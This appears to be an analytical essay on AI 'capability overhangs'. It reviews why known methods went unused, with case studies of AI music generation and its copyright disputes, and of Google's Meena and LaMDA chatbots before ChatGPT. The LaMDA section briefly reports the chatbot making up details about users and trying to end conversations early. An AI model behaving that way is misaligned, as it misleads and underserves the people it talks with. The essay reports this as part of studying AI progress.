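# Known AI methods that went unused: case histories and what they imply for sudden jumps and forecasts

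## What it means for a known method to go unused

A capability overhang is a gap between what artificial intelligence (AI) could do with means already available and what people see it do. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in late November 2022. For most of that year, outside programmers could already pay to use the underlying language models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's, but nobody made a popular chatbot out of them. "I think the pieces were there for a while," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a January 2023 interview (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). Altman put the wait at about ten months, and Jan Leike, then a team leader at OpenAI, put it at almost a year (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

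Delays like this one matter to AI forecasters because a method that goes unused for years may bring sudden progress once somebody picks it up, and a forecast based on the slow years will miss it. People disagree about how often this happens, partly because writers use "overhang" to mean several different things, and partly because a method that looks ready in hindsight often wasn't ready at the time.

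### How a model gets its abilities

A language model learns its abilities from examples, called training data. Its makers feed these to a large network of adjustable numbers, and a procedure nudges the numbers until the network's predictions improve. In pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning along the way. Post-training is any training that follows. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes this order, pretraining on unlabelled data and then fine-tuning on chosen examples, as the dominant recipe for leading models. Models that produce sound or pictures also learn from examples. One that makes songs has to learn from recordings, so a company afraid to use recordings lacks the data it needs,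 however good its engineers are.

Almost everything new about ChatGPT was in its post-training. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI used its scores to adjust the chatbot further. OpenAI had already used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, but the dialogue data was new. Liam Fedus, who worked on the chatbot, told Heaven that this data helped a lot, while a colleague, John Schulman, said that standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw ability between the models.

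A modest amount of extra training can change what a model is good for. Researchers sometimes measure such a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

### Four things people call an overhang

*On Overhangs and Technological Change* uses "overhang" in a general sense to mean a resource that builds up far beyond what some new process needs, until the process arrives and consumes it quickly. The dry wood that builds up in a forest before a fire is an example. Writers on AI share this general idea but disagree about which resource has built up.

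Some writers use "overhang" to mean unused computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time anyone develops the software. Once one such system exists, there are probably soon a great many. If the software comes first, the earliest systems are expensive and rare. The forum wiki entry *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers define the term in several ways, and that the author's friends did too. The friends' most common answer was that the hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thinks this definition is useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be needed. The post suggests instead that an overhang exists to the extent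 that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, a definition that bears on arguments about pausing AI development. A commenter replied that this has little to do with the question for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term, which was how abruptly things would change once human-level AI existed.

Others mean abilities hidden inside an already trained model. In *Import AI 310*, Jack Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in language models as they grew, and pointed out that people knew of them only because they had built tests for them. He concluded, "Today's models are far more capable than we think." *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) applies the phrase to abilities that come to light after release, when people modify a model or learn to use it better. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can already do, through prompting,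 tools or light further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

How much ability is latent in a model depends on whether one success in many attempts counts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites findings that a model with only pretraining can equal or beat its post-trained version by this measure when both get many attempts at a problem. A model that solves a problem one time in fifty will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 98% chance of at least one correct answer in 200 independent tries. Somebody still has to recognise that answer among the wrong ones, so the ability may be of little use to a customer.

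In January 2026 OpenAI gave the phrase a third meaning, which concerns users more than models. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI estimated the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Among monthly active users of the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning. OpenAI concedes that the token count is an imperfect proxy. It measures effort spent, and a person who only wants letters polished may be missing nothing. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in encouraging heavier use, because it sells these tools.

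OpenAI's wording varied too. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same week, compares what AI can do with the value that people capture from it, which depends on much besides software. Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) describes a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used the phrase "model overhang" for a similar idea, according to NDTV's *Focus Will Shift From Hype To Real-World Use For AI In 2026*.

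*The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026), a newsletter essay from September, gives two examples. Mollick had one current model turn Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a playable 3D game, and had another reconstruct Umberto Eco's library from videos and catalogues. By Mollick's estimate, either job would have taken people weeks, and almost nobody uses the models this way. One of the examples also belongs under hidden abilities, because Mollick did not know that the model could operate Blender, a professional 3D program, until it did so unasked.

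Some measurements from outside the companies that sell AI support the claim. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compared chat records with tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools, on scenarios drawn from a catalogue of occupational tasks. Adoption rates were lower than the share of scenarios the agents completed correctly. The comparison is rough, because the chat records came from older models. The plainer name for this is an "adoption gap". Such a gap can badly distort a forecast of productivity. It is less of a problem for a forecast of what AI can do, since the systems are on sale and anybody can test them.

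In the remaining cases, people understood the method and had sufficient hardware and demand to use it, but decided against building or releasing it for legal, social, commercial or safety reasons. We can call this "reluctance."

### Four tests for a true case

To count as a known method that went unused by choice, a case has to meet four conditions:

1. The method was known: someone had published it, or had it working inside at least one organisation.
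2. The inputs were to hand, meaning data, computing power and skilled staff.
3. Some organisation was in a position to put them together.
4. That organisation held back by choice.

Most slow stretches in the history of AI fail at least one of these conditions. Neural networks, the kind of program behind every system mentioned so far, appeared in the 1960s and took about fifty years to dominate the field. Leech and colleagues attribute most of the delay to missing inputs and an immature technique rather than neglect. Over that period the cost of the relevant computation fell by a factor of trillions, and the internet made it far cheaper to collect and label data for tasks such as image recognition and translation. Ordinary processors handled the arithmetic badly, and the graphics chips that handled it well came out of billions of dollars of spending on realistic 3D images for entertainment.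 Researchers also had to accumulate dozens of engineering tricks before deep networks trained reliably. Nobody in 1975 could have built a modern image recogniser.

Many researchers stayed away from neural networks because they expected them to fail. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI scientist, argued against them for years and once told a presenter, "This is an idea with no future." Many believed that large networks would inevitably fit the quirks of their examples and fail on anything new. These researchers were mistaken about what was possible, which is a form of ignorance rather than reluctance. A reluctant person expects the method to work, or has already seen it work, and declines to use it anyway.

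Cost is harder to classify, because a company can describe almost any refusal as a business decision. A workable rule is to separate the expense of making a product from the consequences of releasing it. If a firm could not pay for the training run, or if each answer would have cost more than any customer would pay, the inputs were not really available. If it could afford the product and expected people to want it, but feared lawsuits, scandal or damage to its existing business, it chose not to use the method. Similarly, recordings are a missing input if nobody has collected them, but not if a company could readily copy them and refrains for fear of the copyright owners.

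The most persistent rival explanation is that the published technique did not yet work well enough to be worth releasing. A demonstration with hand-picked examples does little to rule this out. Better evidence would be an internal system that staff or outsiders used at length, or a second group that soon got good results without new ideas. Even then, the earlier version may have lacked a small improvement that made the difference.

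ChatGPT is a mixed case. The dialogue data was missing, though OpenAI could have commissioned it earlier. Altman recalled urging developers to build a conversational product, and said that they "wouldn't quite do it". This was partly because of OpenAI's own policy. An answer on its developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, ruled out open-ended conversational AI as too risky, and NDTV reported that when the game designer Jason Rohrer built such a chatbot on the older GPT-3, the company told him to dilute it or shut it down.

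### Never built, or built and withheld

Reluctance can stop a project before the system is built or before it is released. If nobody builds the system, capability falls behind the trend it would otherwise have followed, and nobody learns from running the system or makes the improvements that would have come next. If an organisation builds a working system but does not release it, capability has advanced on schedule and only the public's knowledge of it is late. In February 2023, Clark described this second situation when he said of an unreleased music model that the future had arrived and was "locked up in a datacenter" (reprinted in Willison, *4 items tagged "jackclark"*).

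A withheld system may even push AI capability ahead of its past trend. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers companies that use their best unreleased models to speed up their own AI research, so that each model helps produce its successor. Outsiders can notice progress in released systems by trying them, but they probably wouldn't see internal gains unless governance rules required companies to disclose them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that the public and policymakers cannot adjust to models they have never tried, so the eventual release is a more abrupt shock.

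Forecasters need to correct differently for a system that was built but withheld than for one that was never built. A company can release a withheld system overnight, though an insider with access to it could have predicted its arrival. No insider has that kind of evidence about an unbuilt system. Once the reluctance to build it lifts, somebody must still gather data, train a model and fix its faults, and rivals may see the work coming. The capability may therefore arrive less suddenly than it would if a company released a finished system.

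### Dating the delay and measuring the jump

Three quantities describe any such episode. The feasible date is the earliest that a capable organisation could have produced the result with known methods and available inputs. The holding time is the time from that date until the result's public release. The size of the jump, or discontinuity, is the progress that arrives in a single step, measured by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate.

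In a hypothetical test of automatic film dubbing, scored out of 100, public systems stand at 44 in January 2021 and gain 4 points a year. A published method could score 60 that month, using voice recordings and computers that several studios already own. The studios fear lawsuits from actors and do nothing until January 2024, when one of them releases a dubbing system based on the method. The feasible date is January 2021, and the holding time is three years. By the release, public systems have reached 56. The jump is 4 points if the method can still only score 60, and larger if better chips and related research have raised the score it can reach.

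| Yearly rise in what the unused method could score | Score at release, January 2024 | Jump over public systems | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60 | 4 points | 1 |
| 4 points | 72 | 16 points | 4 |
| 8 points | 84 | 28 points | 7 |

A release in January 2021 would have meant a jump of 16 points, or four years. Waiting shrinks that figure in the top row, leaves it alone in the middle one and enlarges it only in the last. In symbols, if J₀ is the jump that was available at the feasible date, H the holding time, v the yearly gain of public systems and f the yearly gain in what the unused method could achieve, then the jump at release is

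J = J₀ + H × (f − v) / v.

A long delay therefore produces a bigger jump only when the unused method's potential grows faster than the systems people can see improve. The calculation also assumes that the studio reaches the method's full potential on the first day. A studio that had built nothing during the wait would more likely release a rougher version and improve it over the following year, so progress would come in several small steps instead of one large one.

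Both the holding time and the explanation for the wait depend on the feasible date, which is the quantity most open to argument. Suppose the studios' recordings were too noisy to train on, and usable ones existed only from July 2023. The holding time would then drop from three years to six months. The public record would still show the same leap in January 2024, but fear of lawsuits would explain only the last six months of the wait, and bad recordings would explain the rest.

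## Generated music: a case where copyright held back the training data

Generated music is the closest real match to the hypothetical dubbing studios. OpenAI published a model that could sing in 2020, and recordings to train on were plentiful. But the American start-up Suno was the first to sell the public a program that turned lyrics into a convincing finished song, and it did so only in 2023. Fear of the record companies explains part of the delay, though probably the smaller part. Until about 2022, the known method was too slow and too noisy to sell, regardless of copyright. After that, Google and others held back, partly for reasons they put in writing.

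### How a model makes a song

A digital recording of CD quality stores 44,100 numbers for every second of sound, each giving the height of the sound wave at that instant. Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *Jukebox*, counted about ten million of them in a four-minute song. A model that guessed these numbers one after another would lose the thread long before the second verse, so music models work on a compressed version instead:

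1. **Compress.** An encoder network turns each tiny slice of sound into a list of numbers, then swaps that list for the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The position of the entry in the codebook is a token. A decoder network learns the reverse trip, and training pushes the pair to reproduce the original sound as closely as possible.
2. **Predict.** A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns to guess each token from the tokens before it and from a description of the music, such as the artist, the genre, the lyrics or a written caption.
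3. **Decode.** To make something new, the program draws tokens one at a time from the transformer's predictions, and the decoder turns the finished sequence into sound.

If z₁ to z_T are the tokens of a song and c is the description, the transformer learns the probability of the whole song as a product of single guesses:

p(z₁, …, z_T | c) = p(z₁ | c) × p(z₂ | z₁, c) × … × p(z_T | z₁, …, z_T₋₁, c)

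Computing each factor takes one run of the network, and each run can start only after the previous one finishes. The time needed to generate a song therefore depends largely on the number of tokens per second of music.

OpenAI's Jukebox had to predict about 7,200 tokens for each second of music. It compressed sound into tokens at three levels, and *Unsupervised Source Separation By Steering Pretrained Music Models* (2021) gives the rates as 344, 1,370 and 5,510 tokens a second. One transformer generated the coarsest level, which could preserve a melody but sounded muffled, and two more, called upsamplers, filled in the detail.

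Google's MusicLM, three years later, needed about 625 tokens per second of audio. Its compressor, SoundStream, stores sound in twelve layers. The first gives a rough approximation, and each later layer encodes the error that remains. Together they use 600 tokens a second. The other 25 are "semantic" tokens, which come from a network that learned to fill gaps in audio and carry the melody, rhythm and longer structure. MusicLM generates the semantic tokens first and the fine detail afterwards. Meta's MusicGen reduced the number of steps further, to about 50 a second, by predicting several layers in each step.

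Diffusion models start from random noise in the compressed space and remove noise from the whole clip in each of a series of passes, rather than predicting one token after another. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans judge in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) that diffusion had reached comparable quality by 2023.

### What the laboratories built, and what they released

OpenAI's MuseNet, from April 2019, generated notes, which a synthesiser then turned into sound. It predicted MIDI events, which are instructions for which note to play, when and how hard, and it could produce four-minute pieces with up to ten instruments. OpenAI put a demonstration online. Generating notes is a far smaller problem than generating audio, but it rules out singing and limits the music to a fixed set of instruments.

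Jukebox followed in spring 2020 and produced the sound itself, including voices. Dhariwal and colleagues scraped 1.2 million songs from the web, half of them in English, and matched them with lyrics from a fan-run site. The main transformer had 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and each upsampler had 1 billion. The training times in the paper add up to roughly 600,000 hours of graphics-chip time, which would cost about $1.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an amount OpenAI could easily afford.

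Jukebox's results were remarkable for 2020, but it was hard to use. Generating one minute of music took about an hour for the coarse tokens and another eight hours for the upsampling. The coarse model could look back only 24 seconds, so its songs had no repeated choruses. Dhariwal and colleagues also heard "scratchiness" in the sound and found the melodies duller than human ones. *KaraSinger* (2021), which describes a lighter singing model, reports that Jukebox skipped words. OpenAI still released the code, the trained model and thousands of samples that nobody had hand-picked, and its researchers hoped that musicians and enthusiasts would find Jukebox useful.

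Google followed in September 2022 with AudioLM, which continued a short clip of speech or piano playing convincingly for dozens of seconds. It learned from sound alone, without transcripts or sheet music. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, January 2023) extended it to music of all kinds and added control by text. The system used three transformers of 430 million parameters each, trained on 280,000 hours of music from a source the paper does not name. In a listening test, people compared pairs of clips and chose the better match to a written caption. Out of 600 comparisons each, MusicLM won 312, Riffusion (a hobbyist diffusion model) won 158, Mubert (which assembles sounds that musicians made in advance) won 97, and real recordings won 472. Judges were told to ignore musical quality, so the test gives little evidence of whether anybody would have enjoyed the clips.

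Agostinelli and colleagues also measured how much the model copied. They gave it up to the first ten seconds of randomly chosen training examples and had it continue each for five more. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched the original token for token, and about 1% matched approximately. The closest approximate matches came from repetitive passages. Copying would presumably be rarer in ordinary use, where customers type a caption and supply no music, although some approximate matches appeared even without a musical opening. Still, 0.2% of the five million clips in the training set would be 10,000 clips, enough to make copyright claims a concern for a company with Google's assets.

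The paper ends by listing the risks, including "potential misappropriation of creative content", and adds that "we have no plans to release models at this point". This is the music model that Jack Clark described as locked up in a datacenter. Google soon opened a version to the public, in May 2023, through sign-ups for AI Test Kitchen, its app for experiments. That version blocked requests for named artists and for vocals.

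Other groups avoided the problem by choosing different recordings. In autumn 2022 Harmonai, a music group backed by Stability AI, released a diffusion model called Dance Diffusion. It generated short clips without text control, and was trained on recordings that were free of copyright or that musicians had volunteered. Harmonai explained, more directly than most in this field, that diffusion models are prone to memorising their examples, so releasing one trained on copyrighted music could lead to legal trouble.

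Meta's MusicGen, released in June 2023, was trained on about 20,000 hours of licensed music with the vocals removed. Meta released the weights for non-commercial use. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) reports that Meta's researchers tested the model for copying and found both exact and partial reproduction. The legal risk was smaller because the recordings were licensed. Stability AI also used licensed recordings, training Stable Audio on 19,500 hours of them. The model could generate 95 seconds of stereo audio in less time than it takes to play.

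| System | Training recordings | Parameters | Predictions per second of music | Output | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox, 2020 | about 600,000 songs in English, out of 1.2 million scraped | 5 billion, plus two upsamplers of 1 billion | about 7,200 | songs with singing, noisy | code and weights |
| MusicLM, January 2023 | 280,000 hours, source unnamed | three stages of 430 million | about 625 | music at 24 kHz, weak vocals | none, then a restricted trial |
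| MusicGen, June 2023 | 20,000 licensed hours | up to 3.3 billion | about 50 | instrumental clips of 30 seconds | weights, non-commercial |
| Suno, on the web from December 2023 | millions of recordings | undisclosed | undisclosed | full songs with singing | commercial product |

### What Suno and Udio did differently

Former Google DeepMind researchers launched Udio, a rival to Suno, in April 2024. Both services let anyone with a web browser generate whole songs with sung lyrics, which the larger companies had not offered. Neither published a technical report, so outsiders can't tell how much of the advance came from a better method. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that every family of generative method they reviewed was already known by 2023, and that later systems differ in what they compress, in their post-training and in whether they plan the song first.

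The difference in data is easier to establish, at least for Suno. In a court answer of 20 October 2026, the company admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP (PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises the filing). Suno denies that any of this was unlawful. Its main defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It argues that it copied the recordings out of public view, to make a new product.

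Suno's backers knew about the copyright risk. Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, told *Rolling Stone* in March 2024 that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started with record label deals, because he thought it needed to make the product without those constraints. OpenAI had also scraped songs, in 2020, but for a research release that few people could run. Suno and Udio built businesses on scraped songs, and newcomers in other industries accept this kind of risk for the same reasons.

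The labels sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, within months of Udio's launch. Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025 and agreed to a licensing deal. Warner announced agreements with Udio on 19 November and with Suno on 25 November. In September 2026 Suno introduced its v6 models, named Warner, BMG and Believe as partners, and said it would retire its older models.

On 18 September 2026, Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno, over 60,202 recordings that the judge had said belonged in a parallel case (PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026)). They allege that Suno developed v6 partly from the older models' songs and users' reactions to them, and that the unlicensed recordings therefore still shape the new product. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so damages could theoretically reach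 about $9 billion. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the new suit until it rules on fair use in the original one (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). The court had still not made that ruling more than two years after the first complaint.

Musicians have also sued. Their American union sued Warner and Universal companies in June 2026, alleging that the labels failed to notify and pay performers when they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio. The songwriter Jason Isbell and several others have proposed a class action against Suno, which they say exploits their identities (Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). Sony has filed a second suit in New York over thousands of recordings, apparently against Udio (Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

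Only a German court has decided the central question so far. The rights society GEMA won its case against Suno (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*) on 31 July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court found that Suno had infringed the copyright in six compositions. The judges held Suno liable for the copies made for training, for what its v3.5 and v4 models had memorised, and for the songs they generated. They applied American law to the copies Suno made in the United States and rejected fair use on those facts. The judgment is not final, but it concerns the risk that Harmonai and Google had named in 2022 and 2023, so their caution was not unfounded.

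### Songs on the charts

By 2026 generated music was good enough, or at least popular enough, to compete with ordinary releases. "Rubberz", a synth-pop single by the rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Fenix denied using AI. A producer then showed how easily the music generator Treblo could imitate the song, and one of Treblo's founders said someone appeared to have used its model. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz"* (2026) calls "Rubberz" the first AI-generated song on the Hot 100.

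In South Korea, a ballad called "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached number one on the Melon Top 100, the country's most closely watched chart, on 13 November 2026. Two professional songwriters wrote the words and had Suno create the melody, arrangement and vocals. They then refined the melody and chords and corrected the singer's unnatural Korean (Pyo, 2026, *AI music tops local chart*). On 29 November the song also won a weekly television contest with 4,997 points, of which 4,883 came from digital music and none from album sales or the live vote (Pyo, 2026, *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate*). A great many people were playing the song, but it had no star for fans to vote for.

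Both hits came at least two and a half years after Suno's website opened, and Suno went through several generations of models in between. A forecaster who expected chart-topping songs as soon as developers stopped being reluctant to train on copyrighted music would have correctly predicted the hits but expected them too early.

### Reluctance, or a technique that was not ready?

The first of the four tests is whether the method was known, and in 2020 and 2021 it was known only in part. Jukebox showed that a network could generate singing, but it fell well short of a product because its music was noisy, had little overall structure and was slow to generate. Copyright was not the reason, since OpenAI had enough recordings. It had scraped 1.2 million songs and trained the final model on only the 600,000 or so in English, to make the singing intelligible.

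Jukebox would also have been expensive to run. If its nine hours of work for each minute of music ran on one chip at $2 an hour, a three-minute song would cost $54 and take 27 hours. Making several songs at once on the same chip would reduce the cost per song but not the wait. Few customers would have paid for that, especially for a song without a repeating chorus. Jukebox counts as a case of missing inputs under the rule for separating costs from consequences.

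Someone who favours the reluctance reading can answer that these engineering problems had known remedies. Dhariwal and colleagues proposed distillation, in which a faster model learns to imitate a slow one, but OpenAI released no faster successor in the years before Suno. Perhaps it saw no business in a product that the labels would sue over. But its researchers also had plenty of other work to do, and no statement from the company establishes which explanation is right.

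Google's MusicLM points towards the technical explanation. Its three transformers together had about a quarter of the parameters of Jukebox's main one, yet its music sounded cleaner. The gain came largely from better compression and from the semantic tokens, which grew out of work on general audio and speech. Modrzejewski and colleagues also credit these two advances with making Jukebox's approach fast enough to use. Fear of record labels is very unlikely to have delayed research on compressing speech.

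A shortage of labelled audio is a weaker explanation, at least for songs. Agostinelli and colleagues named it as an obstacle because earlier systems that generated sound from captions had less than 5,000 hours of captioned audio to learn from, while image generators had vast collections of captioned pictures. Google got around this with MuLan, a network that maps a clip and its description to nearby points in a shared space, so the music model could train on audio alone and still accept text prompts when generating. But songs already come with an artist, a genre and lyrics, and Jukebox had earlier shown that these were enough to control generated singing.

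A shortage of researchers is also a plausible explanation, but it is hard to separate from reluctance over copyright. If able researchers avoided music because they expected their employers' lawyers to block any release, that reluctance caused the shortage.

From January 2023, there is a much stronger case that reluctance held generated music back. Google had a working method, hundreds of thousands of hours of music, the chips and the staff, but it declined to release its model, MusicLM, because of risks that included misappropriation. MusicLM meets all four tests for instrumental music and belongs among the systems that were built and withheld. Google withheld it for only about four months, then released it to the public in a restricted trial.

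No large laboratory, however, had shown that it could make full songs with good singing. Agostinelli and colleagues listed lyrics and vocal quality among the topics for future work. Google blocked vocals and Meta removed them, which suggests that both companies preferred to avoid singing, but neither decision proves that the singing would have been good. If reluctance delayed such songs, it did so mostly by keeping people from building systems that could make them.

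Later open models and one small company help to show how hard the remaining work was, since none of them needed Google's resources. Open systems began generating full songs in 2025, within a year of the commercial products, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. SongGen was trained on 2,000 hours of public data and produced sung passages of up to 30 seconds. DiffRhythm made complete songs in seconds. Jam used a small network to generate full songs and let the user control the timing of each word. Treblo, the company behind the tool used for "Rubberz", is a team of four in San Francisco that started in 2023, according to *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

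This evidence deserves less weight because these teams had the tools of 2024 and 2025 and knew from Suno that such systems were possible, which spared them wasted effort. It is also unclear how much data such systems need. Muse, an open model that makes four-minute songs, trained on only 7,800 hours of licensed music. But those songs were synthetic and required an earlier generator, so Muse does not show that scraping was unnecessary. The Chinese system Qwen-Music used more than five million hours. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that differences in quality between such systems may partly reflect differences in data.

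### When could somebody have built it?

Programs can now turn lyrics into a whole song with clear singing, quickly enough for use on a website. The public got one in December 2023, counting from the opening of Suno's site.

The earliest defensible date for feasibility is about mid-2022. SoundStream appeared in mid-2021, Jukebox had already shown how to condition a model on lyrics, and a well-funded team might have combined the two within a year. One of Google's own experiments gives this some support. When Agostinelli and colleagues removed the semantic stage from MusicLM, the measured audio quality stayed about the same and the match with the caption worsened only slightly. But the music's long-term structure suffered, as it did in another Google-affiliated system that predicted SoundStream tokens directly. A song made this way in 2022 might therefore have sounded clean but been poorly structured.

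The other end of the range is autumn 2023. AudioLM's method became public only in September 2022 and its extension to varied music in January 2023, and someone still had to work out how to generate singing. Suno was as incautious about copyright as any company in the field, and it still took until late 2023. A large laboratory with more chips might have been faster, though probably not by years.

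That leaves a holding time of somewhere between two or three months and a year and a half, with the first half of 2023 as the most likely feasible date. Counting from Jukebox would give more than three and a half years, but it would attribute to copyright a delay that came mostly from poor compression and slow generation. The true figure could be higher if legal fear kept people from working on music after 2020, because the needed improvements in compression and speed might otherwise have come sooner. We can't tell from the publication record how much sooner.

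In the summer of 2023, the best open model made 30-second instrumentals, and by the end of the year a website was producing sung verses and choruses. The change felt sudden, but nobody can say how many years of earlier progress it equaled, because there is no common scale for measuring the earlier rate. There is still no accepted test for full songs, and the usual automatic measure of audio quality tracks human preferences in music only weakly.

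The music case shows that fear of copyright changed which recordings capable organisations used and what they let the public try. We cannot use it to estimate how common such delays are, and it is not a random sample. We notice it because Suno later succeeded. If a company avoided a method that would have failed anyway, no later success would draw our attention to it.

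## Google's chatbots and the launch of ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot that could hold a decent conversation almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its executives repeatedly refused to let the public try it. But Google had not finished building the kind of helpful assistant that made ChatGPT popular, so the executives' reluctance explains less of the delay than people often suppose. This case is better documented than the music case, because former employees have described the refusals and leaders at both companies have given their own accounts.

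### Meena and its conversation scores

Google's chatbot was originally called Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a network of 2.6 billion parameters on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Meena learned only to predict the next token of a reply from the messages before it, whereas many chatbots of the time relied on hand-written rules or stock answers. At each turn, the program randomly sampled 20 replies from the network and picked the one with the highest probability.

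Paid workers then chatted with Meena about anything they liked, for 14 to 28 turns. Judges marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. Specificity mattered because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for the best rival chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot.

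Adiwardana and colleagues also found a cheap way to predict these ratings. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [log p(t₁) + … + log p(t_N)] ),

where each probability is the one the model gave to that token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Meena's was 10.2. Across many versions of the model, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the human scores. Bigger models trained on more text generally have lower perplexity, so Google had good reason in early 2020 to expect that a larger Meena would talk better.

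However, the scores mostly measured small talk. Meena could improvise a joke about horses going to "Hayvard", but the fixed set of test conversations did not measure whether it could do basic sums or answer factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. An earlier version repeated itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations. A rule that deleted repetitive draft replies fixed most of the problem and raised the score from 74% to 79%.

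### LaMDA's training in safety and facts

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, later joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a version that had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and was trained on nearly forty times as many words. Its larger size improved its conversation but did little for its safety, because the model imitated text that contained both safe and unsafe remarks. It also stated falsehoods fluently.

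To address these problems, Google paid workers to hold thousands of conversations with LaMDA and label its replies. The finished system used the labels in four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model writes several possible replies.
2. **Filter.** The same model estimates how likely each reply is to be safe, and the program discards any below a threshold.
3. **Check.** The model can send queries to a search engine, a calculator and a translator, then rewrite the reply to fit what it finds.
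4. **Rank.** The program picks the reply with the highest value of 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is the model's estimate of how likely a human judge would be to apply that label.

In one conversation, LaMDA wrote in a draft that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though her first solo exhibitions were in the 1970s, late in Miró's life. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

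With this training, LaMDA could support 73.2% of its factual replies with a known source. If errors were independent, a user who asked five factual questions would get five supported answers about one time in five. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA was still far behind the human workers on safety and factual support when those workers could use search tools.

Google's researchers also tested how helpful LaMDA was in two roles. Speaking as Mount Everest, it gave helpful replies 65% of the time, against 18% for the same model without the extra training. As a music adviser, it scored 57%, against 31%. Sometimes it promised to answer later, tried to end the conversation early or made up details about the user. The paper calls the system a recipe that Google could eventually use to make production-ready versions.

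### The requests that Google refused

The developers had wanted outsiders to use the chatbot long before that paper appeared. According to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the team proposed a limited release of Meena, similar to OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

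Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had started the project, kept asking to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demonstration.

In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google said then that it hoped to use the technology in Assistant, Search and its office software, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023). Pichai later asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies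 that November. The company opened its role-playing chatbots to the public in 2022.

In May 2022, Google introduced AI Test Kitchen, an app that let users try LaMDA only in a constrained form. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired that year after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered releasing LaMDA at the May conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused an internal dispute. He may have meant a less restricted version than the one in the app.

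### Why Google waited

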